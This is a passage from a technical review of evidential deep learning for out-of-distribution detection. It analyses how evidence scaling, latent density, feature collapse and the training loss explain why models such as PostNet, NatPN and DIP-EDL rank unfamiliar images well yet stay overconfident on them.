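A hundredfold increase in evidence left accuracy at 94.8% and did not change the ranking, with AUROC staying at 0.901 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on the house numbers. But the OOD Brier score nearly doubled on CIFAR-100 and more than tripled on the house numbers. The ID Brier score on CIFAR-10 also fell by a fifth, so Carlotti and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that the model is robust to the scale of the density and that only the OOD Brier score varies. Both changes occur because more evidence raises confidence everywhere, which improves the score where the classifier is usually right and worsens it where no class is correct.

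The OOD score rose more slowly than it would have if all OOD images had similar amounts of evidence. In a related test, Carlotti and colleagues replaced the standardized log-densities with random noise, which gave nearly every image thousands of units of evidence and made w almost 1. The resulting OOD Brier score on CIFAR-100, 0.700, was therefore nearly that of the classifier alone. If every CIFAR-100 image had the same evidence, the score of 0.213 at a constant of 0.1 would imply about 12 units per image, and a hundred times as much evidence would raise the score to 0.69. The measured score was 0.419. The evidence must therefore vary enormously between images, with many far above ten units at every tested scale and many others far below.

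The formula for DIP-EDL's evidence shows how low the density must be before confidence falls. The evidence is 40,000 units at the training set's average log-density and is divided by e for each standard deviation below that average. If the classifier is certain of its answer, confidence drops to 0.99 at 3.8 standard deviations below the average and to 0.20 only at 10.4. Multiplying the evidence by 0.1 lowers the 10.4 to 8.1. An OOD image can easily have a lower density than most CIFAR-10 images, and so contribute to a high AUROC, without being anywhere near eight standard deviations below their average.

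The scale made almost no difference on digits. As it rose from 0.1 to 10, the OOD Brier score on the Japanese characters went from 0.0005 to 0.0034. The OOD score on Omniglot stayed at zero to four decimal places, and the ID score stayed at about 0.009. DIP-EDL's density separates the digits from these characters so widely that a broad range of scales keeps both the ID and OOD scores low. The scale matters much more on CIFAR-10, where the evidence on many OOD images overlaps with that on ID images.

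### Removing the sample size

The experiments in which Carlotti and colleagues removed components of DIP-EDL also show the effect of scale, since leaving out the number of training examples amounts to a constant of 1/40,000. The classifier is the same in all four versions, and its accuracy is 95%:

| Components that set the total evidence | ID Brier score | AUROC on CIFAR-100 | OOD Brier score on CIFAR-100 | OOD Brier score on SVHN |
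|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size and density | 0.098 | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.103 |
| Density only | 0.765 | 0.900 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| Sample size only | 0.083 | 0.504 | 0.695 | 0.641 |
| Neither | 0.754 | 0.502 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Removing the sample size made the predictions on CIFAR-100 almost exactly uniform and did not change the ranking. It also made the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 much worse. The Brier score there rose to 0.765, not far below the 0.9 of a uniform prediction, because a typical image now has one unit of evidence instead of 40,000. Its predicted class therefore has a probability of only 2/11, or 0.18, even though the model still classifies 95% of the images correctly.

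The version with neither component allows an exact check of the formula for the OOD Brier score. In that version, every image has one unit of evidence, so w is 1/11 and w² is 1/121. With the sample size only, w is practically 1. By the formula, the OOD score should therefore be 121 times lower without the sample size, which gives 0.0057 on CIFAR-100 and 0.0053 on the house numbers. Both predictions match the measurements to four decimal places, and so do the corresponding predictions for the digit model.

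The same experiment on digits had a similar result. Without the sample size, the ID Brier score rose from 0.008 to 0.720, and the OOD score on the Japanese characters fell from 0.0014 to zero.

A constant of 1/40,000 is too small, and constants of 0.1 and above leave a CIFAR-10 model considerably confident on CIFAR-100 images. Carlotti and colleagues report no results for constants in between. A better compromise may exist in this untested range. With a constant of 0.01, a typical CIFAR-10 image would still have 400 units of evidence and a confidence of up to 0.98. It would still be a compromise, because an AUROC of 0.90 means that a tenth of the pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 image are ranked in the wrong order.

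### The unit of density

The size of the evidence matters enough to need a good justification, but in PostNet it depends on the unit of length in the latent space. Stretching a six-dimensional latent space by a factor of two in every direction spreads the same probability over 2⁶, or 64, times the volume, so every density becomes 64 times lower. This changes the total evidence but not the relative distances, the ranking of the inputs, or the class probabilities calculated from the densities by Bayes' theorem.

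In the example at the start, such a stretch would change the constant from 1 to 1/64, lowering confidence on OOD inputs from 0.87 to 0.18 without adding any information about which inputs are unfamiliar. In sixteen dimensions, the same twofold stretch would divide the evidence by 65,536.

The choice of unit matters because the evidence changes with it and the prior count does not. Evidence is measured in examples per unit of volume, whereas the prior is a plain number, so adding the two makes sense only for a particular volume. PostNet's batch-normalization layer in effect sets the unit by giving each latent coordinate a standard deviation of about one, but this is a convention, and two would have been just as legitimate. The layer also standardizes all classes together, so it does not determine how tightly each class clusters. For a Gaussian class of 6,000 examples in six dimensions, the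 evidence at the centre is 24 if the cluster's standard deviation is 1, about 1,550 if it is 0.5 and about 99,000 if it is 0.25.

### NatPN's certainty budget

NatPN sets the scale explicitly, through a budget that grows with the latent dimension H. Charpentier and colleagues considered three options for this budget. The largest, (4π)^(H/2), exactly offsets the decline of density with dimension, so samples from a standard Gaussian receive one unit of evidence on average.

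They compared the three options with a budget of 1 and with a budget equal to the number of training examples, which was 48,000 for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for sixteen latent dimensions and a flow with sixteen radial layers. The AUPR is computed by ranking inputs by evidence, with ID inputs as positives.

| Budget | MNIST accuracy | AUPR, MNIST against K-MNIST | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUPR, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
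|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.993 | 84.8% | 0.755 |
| e⁸ (about 3,000) | 99.5% | 0.994 | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Number of training examples | 99.4% | 0.959 | 86.4% | 0.740 |
| e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) | 99.4% | 0.935 | 87.9% | 0.778 |
| (4π)⁸ (about 620 million) | 99.4% | 0.904 | 88.2% | 0.685 |

Here the ranking does change with the budget, unlike in the scaling experiment with DIP-EDL, because Charpentier and colleagues set the budget before training, so the encoder and the flow can adapt to it. For a confidence of 0.99, the density at an MNIST image has to reach 890 with a budget of 1, but only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with a budget of 620 million. The model's Brier score on MNIST barely changed across the five budgets, so training must have made up for most of the difference by concentrating the density more or less tightly. A small budget forces the density to be concentrated, which may be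 why it gave the better ranking on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 shows no such pattern.

Training cannot always compensate for evidence that is too small at the start. In 32 dimensions, with a budget of 1 and only eight radial layers, the CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 10% and the same Brier score as a uniform prediction. Apparently, its evidence was never large enough for it to start learning. The same architecture reached 86% accuracy when the budget was the number of training examples.

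Charpentier and colleagues conclude that budgets that grow with the dimension are more stable, work better in high dimensions and otherwise work about as well as the alternatives. Their results in four dimensions don't fit the claim that they otherwise work about as well. On MNIST with sixteen radial layers, accuracy was 99.4% when the budget was the number of training examples, and between 80% and 97% with the three dimension-dependent budgets. Those budgets are only 7, 55 and 158 in four dimensions, which seems too small.

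The main results use a budget of e⁸ on MNIST and e¹⁶ on CIFAR-10, both with sixteen latent dimensions. The MNIST budget is a sixteenth of the number of training examples, while the CIFAR-10 budget is more than 200 times that dataset's number. A unit of evidence in one model therefore has no fixed relation to a unit in the other or to an observed image. The budgets were chosen without measuring confidence on OOD inputs, so the ablation does not show how the choice affected that confidence.

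### Evidence as a count of training examples

One could object that density times sample size does have a natural unit, because Charpentier and colleagues and Carlotti and colleagues both interpret it as a number of examples at or near the input. That number is a fact about the data, so a designer cannot freely multiply it by ten. On this view, high confidence on OOD inputs would show only that the density is wrong.

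The reply is correct about the sample size. Twice as many examples from the same distribution mean twice as many near any given input, and a multiplier that ignored this would be hard to defend. But the expected number of examples in a small neighbourhood is n · p(x) · V, where V is the neighbourhood's volume. Both groups' formulas leave out V, which amounts to setting it to one in whatever units the space happens to have. If they included V, the unit of length would not matter, because stretching the space would increase V by the same factor by which it lowers the density.

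A unit of volume is often a poor choice. The product of density and volume approximates a count only if the density is nearly constant across the neighbourhood, and a unit cube is far too large for that when the cluster is tight. In the example at the start, a density of 10 turns 6,000 training examples into 60,000 units of evidence, although no neighbourhood can contain more than 6,000 examples. For the Gaussian class in six dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.5, a cube of volume one around the centre contains about 600 of the 6,000 examples, but the formula gives 1,550. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the cube contains practically all 6,000, and the formula gives 24 million.

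Choosing V well would require knowing how close a training example must be to a new input to be informative about its label. That depends on how quickly the class probabilities change from one point to another, which the density alone does not show.

DIP-EDL avoids the unit problem by standardizing its log-densities. Stretching its 640-dimensional feature space by a factor of two subtracts about 444 from every log-density and from their average, so the standardized values stay the same. But an image of average log-density gets as much evidence as if all n = 40,000 training images lay in its neighbourhood, including those of the other nine classes. The theorem that DIP-EDL converges to the true class probabilities does not justify this amount of evidence, because it would also hold with 0.1n or 10n in place of n.

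The scaling experiment also tests whether n is the natural multiplier. If it were, one might expect at least one measure of calibration to be best at a constant of 1. On CIFAR-10 none was. The ID Brier score kept improving as the constant rose to 10, and both OOD scores kept improving as it fell to 0.1.

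## The latent space and its density as an explanation

Rescaling the evidence works only if OOD inputs have a much lower density than ID inputs. On CIFAR-10, many don't. The encoder may place unfamiliar images close to familiar ones in the latent space, or the density model may overestimate the density where the unfamiliar images land. A better density model would correct an overestimate, but it could not separate images that the encoder has mapped to the same place.

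### Feature collapse

A classifier needs only the features that distinguish its classes, so training does little to preserve the others. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in features that the encoder discards, the encoder maps it among the training examples, where the density is high. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Charpentier and colleagues write in their NatPN paper that if the task is to classify objects by shape, the latent space may contain no information about colour, and NatPN will then probably fail to detect a change of colour. A blue banana would have the same latent vector as a yellow one, and so the same density, evidence and class probabilities. Changing the density model or the certainty budget would not help, because both work only with the latent vector.

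PostNet's digit encoder unavoidably loses some information. It reduces 784 pixel values to six coordinates, so within each linear region of the network, an image can change in at least 778 independent directions without changing its latent vector. This loss does no harm if OOD images also differ from digits in the remaining directions.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) analyses the case in which all training images come from one domain, such as X-rays. Knowing whether an image is an X-ray helps to detect a holiday photograph but does not help to diagnose a disease. The paper proves that an encoder retains no information about the domain if its training keeps only what is relevant to the labels. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the paper also analyses partial collapse. It uses Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately one can guess a variable from partial information about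 it. For example, if ID and OOD inputs are equally common and the latent vector carries half a bit of information about whether an input is OOD, any detector that uses this vector misclassifies at least 11% of inputs.

### Full and partial collapse

Under full collapse, every OOD input would land among the training examples in latent space just as a new ID input does, and the AUROC would be 0.5. This would ruin the ranking as well as the calibration, so full collapse cannot explain a model that ranks well.

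Perhaps a minority of the OOD inputs collapse fully and account for all the unwarranted confidence. The AUROC limits how large this minority can be. If a share q of the OOD inputs has the same distribution of evidence as the ID inputs, half of the pairs that include them are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is at most 1 − q/2. Since no input can have an OOD Brier score above 0.9, these inputs contribute at most 0.9q to the average. The table applies both limits to scores that Carlotti and colleagues measured, assuming that they ranked inputs by α₀:

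| Model and OOD set | AUROC | Largest share that can have collapsed fully | Largest contribution to the OOD Brier score | Measured OOD Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet, K-MNIST | 0.960 | 8% | 0.07 | 0.492 |
| DIP-EDL, CIFAR-100 | 0.900 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.330 |
| DIP-EDL, SVHN | 0.969 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.103 |

Full collapse could explain a little over half of DIP-EDL's scores but only about a seventh of PostNet's. Most of PostNet's unwarranted confidence must come from Japanese characters to which it assigns less evidence than it does to typical digits, but still too much.

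Partial collapse would produce good ranking with poor calibration. The encoder keeps some of the difference between the characters and the digits, so the characters land at the edge of a cluster instead of in its middle or far outside it. Suppose that 6,000 digits of one class form a Gaussian cluster in six dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction, and that the other nine classes have negligible density there. A character 3.5 standard deviations from the centre has less evidence than about 94% of the digits in the class, but its 217 units of evidence still give a confidence of 0.96. At five standard deviations, the confidence would be 0.13.

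PostNet could also produce the same scores without any collapse, if the character's true density were practically zero and the flow overestimated it.

### Errors in the density estimate

Carlotti and colleagues attribute DIP-EDL's remaining overconfidence on CIFAR-10 to the density model. They plotted histograms of its confidence on ID and OOD images. When the training set is digits, the density of unfamiliar characters is low enough to bring confidence down to the uniform prior. With CIFAR-10, the estimated density of many OOD images stays high enough to preserve the classifier's confidence. They say this is because density is harder to estimate in the "higher-dimensional space" of the CIFAR-10 model.

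The number of dimensions cannot be the reason, because the digit model estimates density over 784 pixel values and the CIFAR-10 model over 640 features. The models also differ in their density estimators, with a ten-layer flow for digits and a single Gaussian per class for CIFAR-10, and photographs vary more than digits. The histograms don't distinguish a poor density estimate from feature collapse. If CIFAR-100 images have similar features to CIFAR-10 images, even a perfect estimate of the feature density would be high for them.

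Carlotti and colleagues also tested how sensitive DIP-EDL is to errors in the density. They added random Gaussian noise to the standardized log-densities of the CIFAR-10 model, and in a final test replaced the log-densities with noise altogether:

| Standard deviation of the noise | ID Brier score | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | OOD Brier score, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | OOD Brier score, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
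| 0 | 0.100 | 0.901 | 0.321 | 0.963 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.873 | 0.317 | 0.951 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.800 | 0.310 | 0.900 | 0.151 |
| Noise only | 0.085 | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.502 | 0.651 |

They conclude that DIP-EDL is robust to an imprecise density. This seems to conflict with their claim that density estimation causes the overconfidence, but the noise represents only one kind of error. It raises the evidence on an OOD image as often as it lowers it, so the effects on the average Brier score largely cancel. They did not test an estimate that is too high on nearly all OOD images, where the effects would not cancel in this way. Their scaling experiment comes closest, since multiplying the evidence by ten adds 2.3 to every standardized log-density, but that includes the ID images.

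A density over many features can be too high on OOD images even when the features separate them well from ID images. Suppose that ID images follow a standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions, and that OOD images follow the same distribution shifted by five standard deviations along one direction. That direction alone separates the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998. The shift lowers the log-density by 12.5 on average. But the log-density of ID images already has a standard deviation of 17.9, because it sums small deviations in all 640 directions, so ranking by density gives an AUROC of only 0.69. DIP-EDL divides log-densities by this standard deviation, which turns the drop of 12.5 into 0.7 and reduces the evidence only from 40,000 to about 20,000.

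A shift large enough to raise the AUROC to 0.90 would still leave about 6,000 units of evidence and a confidence above 0.99. The model therefore ranks well but is overconfident, even though this idealized example assumes an exact density estimate and no feature collapse. The real CIFAR-10 model is less confident than this on CIFAR-100 images, so its features must spread out more than the example assumes.

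Li and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. In four ImageNet classifiers, they measured how far each image's features lay from the nearest class, scaling distances by the covariance of the features. Restricting the features to the principal components that best separated ID from OOD images raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they needed OOD images to find those components, and the best components for one OOD set could make detection worse on another.

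They also fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet features, as DAEDL and DIP-EDL do for their own features. Gradually replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix made the density fit the ID data worse but improved OOD detection at every step, so a more accurate density does not always rank inputs better.

### Changing the flow and the training

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) varied the parts of NatPN separately in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They usually trained a ResNet encoder as an ordinary classifier, then continued training it together with the flow. They trained on CIFAR-100 in most experiments, and they averaged the AUROC over five OOD sets: house numbers, the same images with out-of-range pixel values, faces, microscope images of tissue, and another collection of object photographs. They did not measure confidence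 on these sets, so their results concern only ranking.

The strongest evidence that the quality of the density model matters comes from changing the flow. With the simple radial flow that PostNet also uses, ranking by evidence gave an AUROC of 0.510, hardly better than chance. A more flexible flow raised it to 0.729. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 72%, so a better classifier does not explain the gain, though the encoder trained together with the flow and its features may also have changed.

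Charpentier and colleagues also found that it helped to separate the training of the encoder from that of the flow, but only in the sense of giving each its own learning rate. On CIFAR-100 this improved both the ID Brier score and the detection of house numbers. Freezing the encoder and training only the flow made the ranking worse:

| Addition to the training | AUROC, encoder and flow trained together | AUROC, encoder frozen |
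|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.535 |
| Batch normalization after the encoder | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Last encoder layer reset and retrained | 0.690 | 0.619 |

Accuracy was about 72% throughout. An encoder trained only as a classifier apparently doesn't arrange its features in a way that a flow can easily fit. These results count against one of the arguments for DIP-EDL, that separate training is better in general. They don't refute it for DIP-EDL itself, which fits Gaussians, not a flow, to frozen features.

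The encoder's pretraining also mattered. With a larger encoder, the AUROC was 0.769 after pretraining on CIFAR-100, 0.858 without pretraining and 0.891 after pretraining on ImageNet. Feature collapse could explain this order, since ImageNet's thousand classes require more varied features than CIFAR-100's hundred. But the model without pretraining also had ten times as many epochs of joint training, so its score is not directly comparable with the other two.

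### Constraints against collapse

The direct way to prevent collapse is to require that inputs that are far apart stay apart in the latent space. A "bi-Lipschitz" constraint does this by bounding distances from both sides:

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents the encoder from merging different inputs, and the upper bound prevents a small change to the input from moving the latent vector very far. Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* that small changes to OOD inputs can raise the confidence of Dirichlet-based models. Designers approximate the two bounds by combining spectral normalization with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

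Other methods add a task, such as reconstructing the image from its features, to make the encoder retain information. Postels and colleagues count PostNet among the methods that preserve information, because its loss implicitly encourages the flow to have high entropy. The effect is probably small, since the entropy term has a weight of only 10⁻⁵.

Charpentier and colleagues tested both kinds of constraint, reconstruction and bi-Lipschitz, on NatPN. In a toy problem, two classes differed in only one of two input coordinates. With the reconstruction task, the encoder could still discard the other coordinate, whereas the bi-Lipschitz constraint preserved it, mainly because of the residual connections. The bi-Lipschitz constraint could improve OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it did not help significantly on CIFAR-100 or the tissue images.

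The constraint also made the models less accurate on shifted images that still had a correct label, such as digits in colour. A shape classifier whose encoder discards colour can still classify a coloured digit, though it cannot detect that the digit is unusual. Forcing the encoder to preserve colour makes the change detectable, but colour may then cause classification errors even though it is irrelevant to the label. Feature collapse is thus partly a side effect of insensitivity to irrelevant changes, which designers want.

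### When unfamiliar images have the higher density

In the 2023 experiments, NatPN usually gave a face more evidence than a CIFAR-100 image. The AUROC by evidence for faces was between 0.24 and 0.33 under all six training schemes. This is worse than overconfidence because rescaling the evidence cannot correct the order.

This kind of reversal is best known from flows trained directly on pixels. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) showed that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 may give images of house numbers a higher likelihood (the density it assigns to an image) than CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC can fall below 0.10. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko et al., 2020) traced the problem to the layers of a common type of flow and reduced it by changing how those layers split the image.

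Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal by the entropy of the images. They start from an identity due to earlier work. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p the model's density. The average of log p on ID inputs minus its average on OOD inputs is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

where KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the distribution is. For a model that fits the ID data well, KL(P‖p) is small. The difference is still negative, and the ranking reversed on average, if the OOD images are so much less varied than the ID images that H(Q) − H(P) outweighs KL(Q‖p).

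Suppose that the 3,072 pixel values in an ID image are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian, and that OOD images have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Even an exact model of the ID data gives the OOD images an average log-density 1,152 higher than that of the ID images. The OOD images lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest but almost no ID images fall. The same can happen in a latent space with many dimensions if the encoder maps unfamiliar images close to the mean of a class.

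To test the role of entropy, Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with flows trained on CIFAR-10 or on faces. As the noise increased, the AUROC rose steadily from a low value to nearly 1. Their detection method adds noise to every test image, and adds more when a separate pretrained network measures less similarity to the training set. The method ranked ID images above OOD images on ten pairs of datasets. It performed about as well when the flow received only the noise, so the useful information came from the pretrained network, and the flow mostly measured how noisy its input was.

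The paradox is a failure of ranking, so it doesn't explain why PostNet ranks Japanese characters correctly but is still confident about them. It also doesn't affect every flow on raw pixels. DIP-EDL's digit model uses such a flow and separates digits from other characters almost perfectly. The entropy explanation is consistent with this result, as long as the characters are not much less varied than the digits.

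### Density depends on the coordinates

A more general objection to ranking by density comes from Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The value of a density depends on the coordinates that describe the data, and the choice of coordinates can change which of two inputs has the higher density. If an invertible function g maps x to new coordinates, then in one dimension the new density at g(x) is

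p(x)/|g′(x)|

Stretching the latent space unevenly can change how inputs rank by density, whereas stretching it evenly changes only the scale of the evidence. For example, a standard Gaussian has a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3. If an invertible map g leaves the region around 0 unchanged and compresses the region around 3 by a factor of 1,000, the density at the image of 3 is 4.4, and the rare value appears more typical than the common one. This happens even though g loses no information and the density is exact in both coordinate systems.

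In a posterior network, the encoder determines the latent coordinates. If it stretches some parts of the latent space more than others, the total evidence changes by a different factor in each part. PostNet's ranking of inputs by α₀ therefore depends on how the encoder happens to stretch the space, even with batch normalization.

Li and colleagues add that the relevant quantity for detection is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, which does not depend on the coordinates but requires knowing the OOD distribution. They illustrate the difference between this ratio and the ID density with ID values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the mean of the model's density far to the left makes it fit the ID data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because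 the density then falls steadily as values increase, and larger values are more likely to be OOD.

These arguments rule out a guarantee that ranking by density works for all encoders and all OOD inputs. They don't imply that it usually fails, and the AUROCs of PostNet and DIP-EDL on digits show that it can work very well.

### Whether a classifier's features can be enough

Li and colleagues argue that no method based on a classifier's features can detect OOD inputs reliably, because those features are learned to separate the training classes. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck.

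They tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. Ordinary detectors are not trained on OOD images, so the oracle's performance on new images indicates the best they could achieve. On ImageNet and a set of similar photographs from other classes, one minus the oracle's AUROC was above 0.05 even for DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better, but ordinary detectors did worse than the linear oracle.

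The older NatPN paper contains a possible reply. Charpentier and colleagues accept that their model detects unfamiliar inputs only with respect to its task, and defend this as a reasonable definition of OOD in practice. On that definition, a blue banana is not OOD for a shape classifier, which can still label it correctly. The reply is convincing for changes that preserve the label, but it doesn't help with new classes, since a dog that the model maps close to trucks in latent space gets a wrong label with high evidence.

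Another reply is that some reported failures come from the tests, not the features. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos. The benchmark treated memos as OOD although the network had trained on them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without the memos, the AUROC was 0.911. Balachandran presents this as complementing Li and colleagues' argument, not refuting it.

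The corrected tests, which measured how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off, support part of that argument. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples separated them from ID examples with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The measurements therefore contained most of the information needed to detect OOD inputs, but it was difficult to know which part of it to use.

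Even with richer features, a detector can still miss most images of new classes from the domain it was trained on. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain and uses a second network, the teacher, to give them broader features. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, a detector that used the teacher's features directly missed 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images of new classes from the training domain.

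The objection is therefore strongest for near-OOD inputs, where the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap and the ranking suffers too. It is weaker for PostNet's results on Japanese characters. The AUROC of 0.960 shows that the latent space contains most of the information needed to tell the characters from digits, so the features alone do not explain why PostNet's confidence drops so little on the characters.

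## The training loss as an explanation

The training loss may partly explain why PostNet assigns too much evidence to the Japanese characters. Several papers argue that losses of this kind cannot train a model to assign the right amount of evidence, because the training data contain only labels, not correct amounts of evidence. If so, the amount would depend on the designer's settings instead of the data.

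### Why labels don't reveal the right amount of evidence

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) starts from the difference between class probabilities and distributions over them. Labels are random draws from the true class probabilities, so we can estimate those probabilities from enough labels. But the true probabilities at an input are fixed, so nobody can observe repeated draws of them. A model therefore has no true Dirichlet distribution to match, and the one it predicts only represents its uncertainty about the class probabilities.

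They set two minimum requirements for a loss, using the example of repeated coin tosses. First, the uncertainty of the loss-minimizing distribution must never rise on average with more tosses, and must fall at some point. Second, as the number of tosses goes to infinity, the distribution must shrink to a single point, the coin's true probability of heads.

Expected cross-entropy alone fails the first requirement because narrowing a distribution around its mean always lowers the loss. After three heads in four tosses, the distribution with the lowest loss puts all its weight on a 75% chance of heads, as it would after three million heads in four million tosses.

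PostNet's entropy term prevents this collapse to a point. Bengs and colleagues claimed that such a loss still violates the second requirement if the term's weight is too large, and the first if it is too small. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in both proofs, which set the entropy of a single point to 0 instead of −∞. With the error corrected, the claim about small weights no longer holds, while the claim about large weights extends to any positive weight, because the distribution then never shrinks to a point, however much data there is.

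The simulations in the 2022 paper don't show this, because their uncertainty falls steadily as the number of tosses grows. The uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by the entropy weight. For a fair coin, 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 and 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10 both give an entropy of 6.53 bits. One would expect this if the penalty were applied once to the whole dataset, like an ordinary Bayesian prior. The loss of an evidential model applies the penalty once per example, so the total penalty grows with the dataset.

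In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any other loss could do better. A loss is "proper" if reporting one's actual belief minimizes the expected loss, and "strictly proper" if no other report does equally well. Cross-entropy is strictly proper for ordinary class probabilities. Now suppose that a model's belief is a distribution Q over probability vectors, and that it reports a distribution R. Its expected loss is

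Σ_y m_y · L(R, y)

where m_y is the mean probability of label y under Q. The belief Q enters only through its mean. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it therefore expect the same loss from any given report. The same reports are best for both, so no loss of this form can be strictly proper.

The theorem in the 2023 paper goes further and states that a loss cannot even be proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is almost continuous and ranks reports only by the mean probability they give the observed label. This part is too strong, because with two classes the Brier score of the mean prediction meets the condition and is proper, though every report with the same mean does equally well. The practical conclusion still holds, since such a loss does not reward a model for reporting the right spread. The second condition covers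 losses that sometimes favour a flatter distribution, and Bengs and colleagues place PostNet's loss in this group. They acknowledge that the two conditions do not cover every loss. Shen and colleagues add that the result applies only to losses that score a prediction against labels, not to training a model to match a known target distribution.

### The optimum of an evidential loss

For the losses that evidential models use, the optimum has an exact formula. Let D be the Dirichlet distribution that a model outputs for an input x, λ the weight of the entropy term, and p(c|x) the true probability of class c. Averaged over the possible labels, PostNet's loss at this input is

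E[−Σ_c p(c|x) · log p_c] − λ · H(D)

where the expectation is over probability vectors drawn from D. The negative entropy −H(D) is the expectation of log D(p), so dividing the loss by λ allows both terms to go into one logarithm:

E[log( D(p) / Π_c p_c^(p(c|x)/λ) )]

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between D and a distribution whose density is proportional to the product in the denominator. That distribution is itself a Dirichlet, with concentrations

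α_c = 1 + (1/λ) · p(c|x)

A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so this is the unique optimum. The true class probabilities sum to one, so the total evidence at the optimum is 1/λ at every input, regardless of the number of training examples or the density of the data. For example, with λ = 0.01, the total is 100 whether the training set contains a thousand images or a billion.

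Shen and colleagues proved this for a family of losses that includes those of PostNet, NatPN and one kind of prior network. Carlotti and colleagues reached the same optimum in 2026 by showing that training is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in an unusual model, where every training example has its own vector of class probabilities and its own prior, and its label counts as 1/λ observations. Each label is evidence only about its own example, which is why more data does not increase the evidence.

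Both results assume a network flexible enough to output any concentrations at any input, training that reaches the lowest possible loss, and a penalty that covers the evidence for all classes. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues penalizes only the evidence for wrong classes. The evidence for the correct class can then keep growing, so a user-set constant does not determine it. PostNet's entropy term covers all the classes, so the formula applies to its loss.

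Carlotti and colleagues checked their result on 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters in the plane. They trained a small network with six values of ν = 1/λ and measured the number of classes divided by the total concentration, a common measure of uncertainty. With two classes and a prior count of one for each, it should equal 2/(2 + ν):

| ν | Predicted uncertainty | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
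| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The agreement is close, but the check used an easy problem and a single random seed, and it measured uncertainty only on the training points. The number of training points was also fixed, so the check does not show that more data would leave the uncertainty unchanged.

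Shen and colleagues varied the amount of training data in experiments focused on four methods, including PostNet and NatPN. As the training set grew, accuracy rose, but epistemic uncertainty on test images stayed almost constant. The measured aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proposes that a model's uncertainty should match how much its predictions would vary if it were trained separately on many fresh datasets of the same size. This variation normally shrinks as the datasets grow, but an evidence of 1/λ does not change.

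### The implied target for PostNet

PostNet's entropy weight is 10⁻⁵, so by the formula its loss is lowest when every training input has 100,000 units of evidence. The target for a single image is larger than the number of images in the MNIST training set (60,000). This target is an inference from the theorem, not a measurement of a trained PostNet.

Real models may stop well short of the target, because the loss changes little near it. With ten classes and all the evidence on the correct one, the two terms are:

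| Evidence | Expected cross-entropy | Entropy term | Total loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 0.991 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 0.9991 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.99999 |

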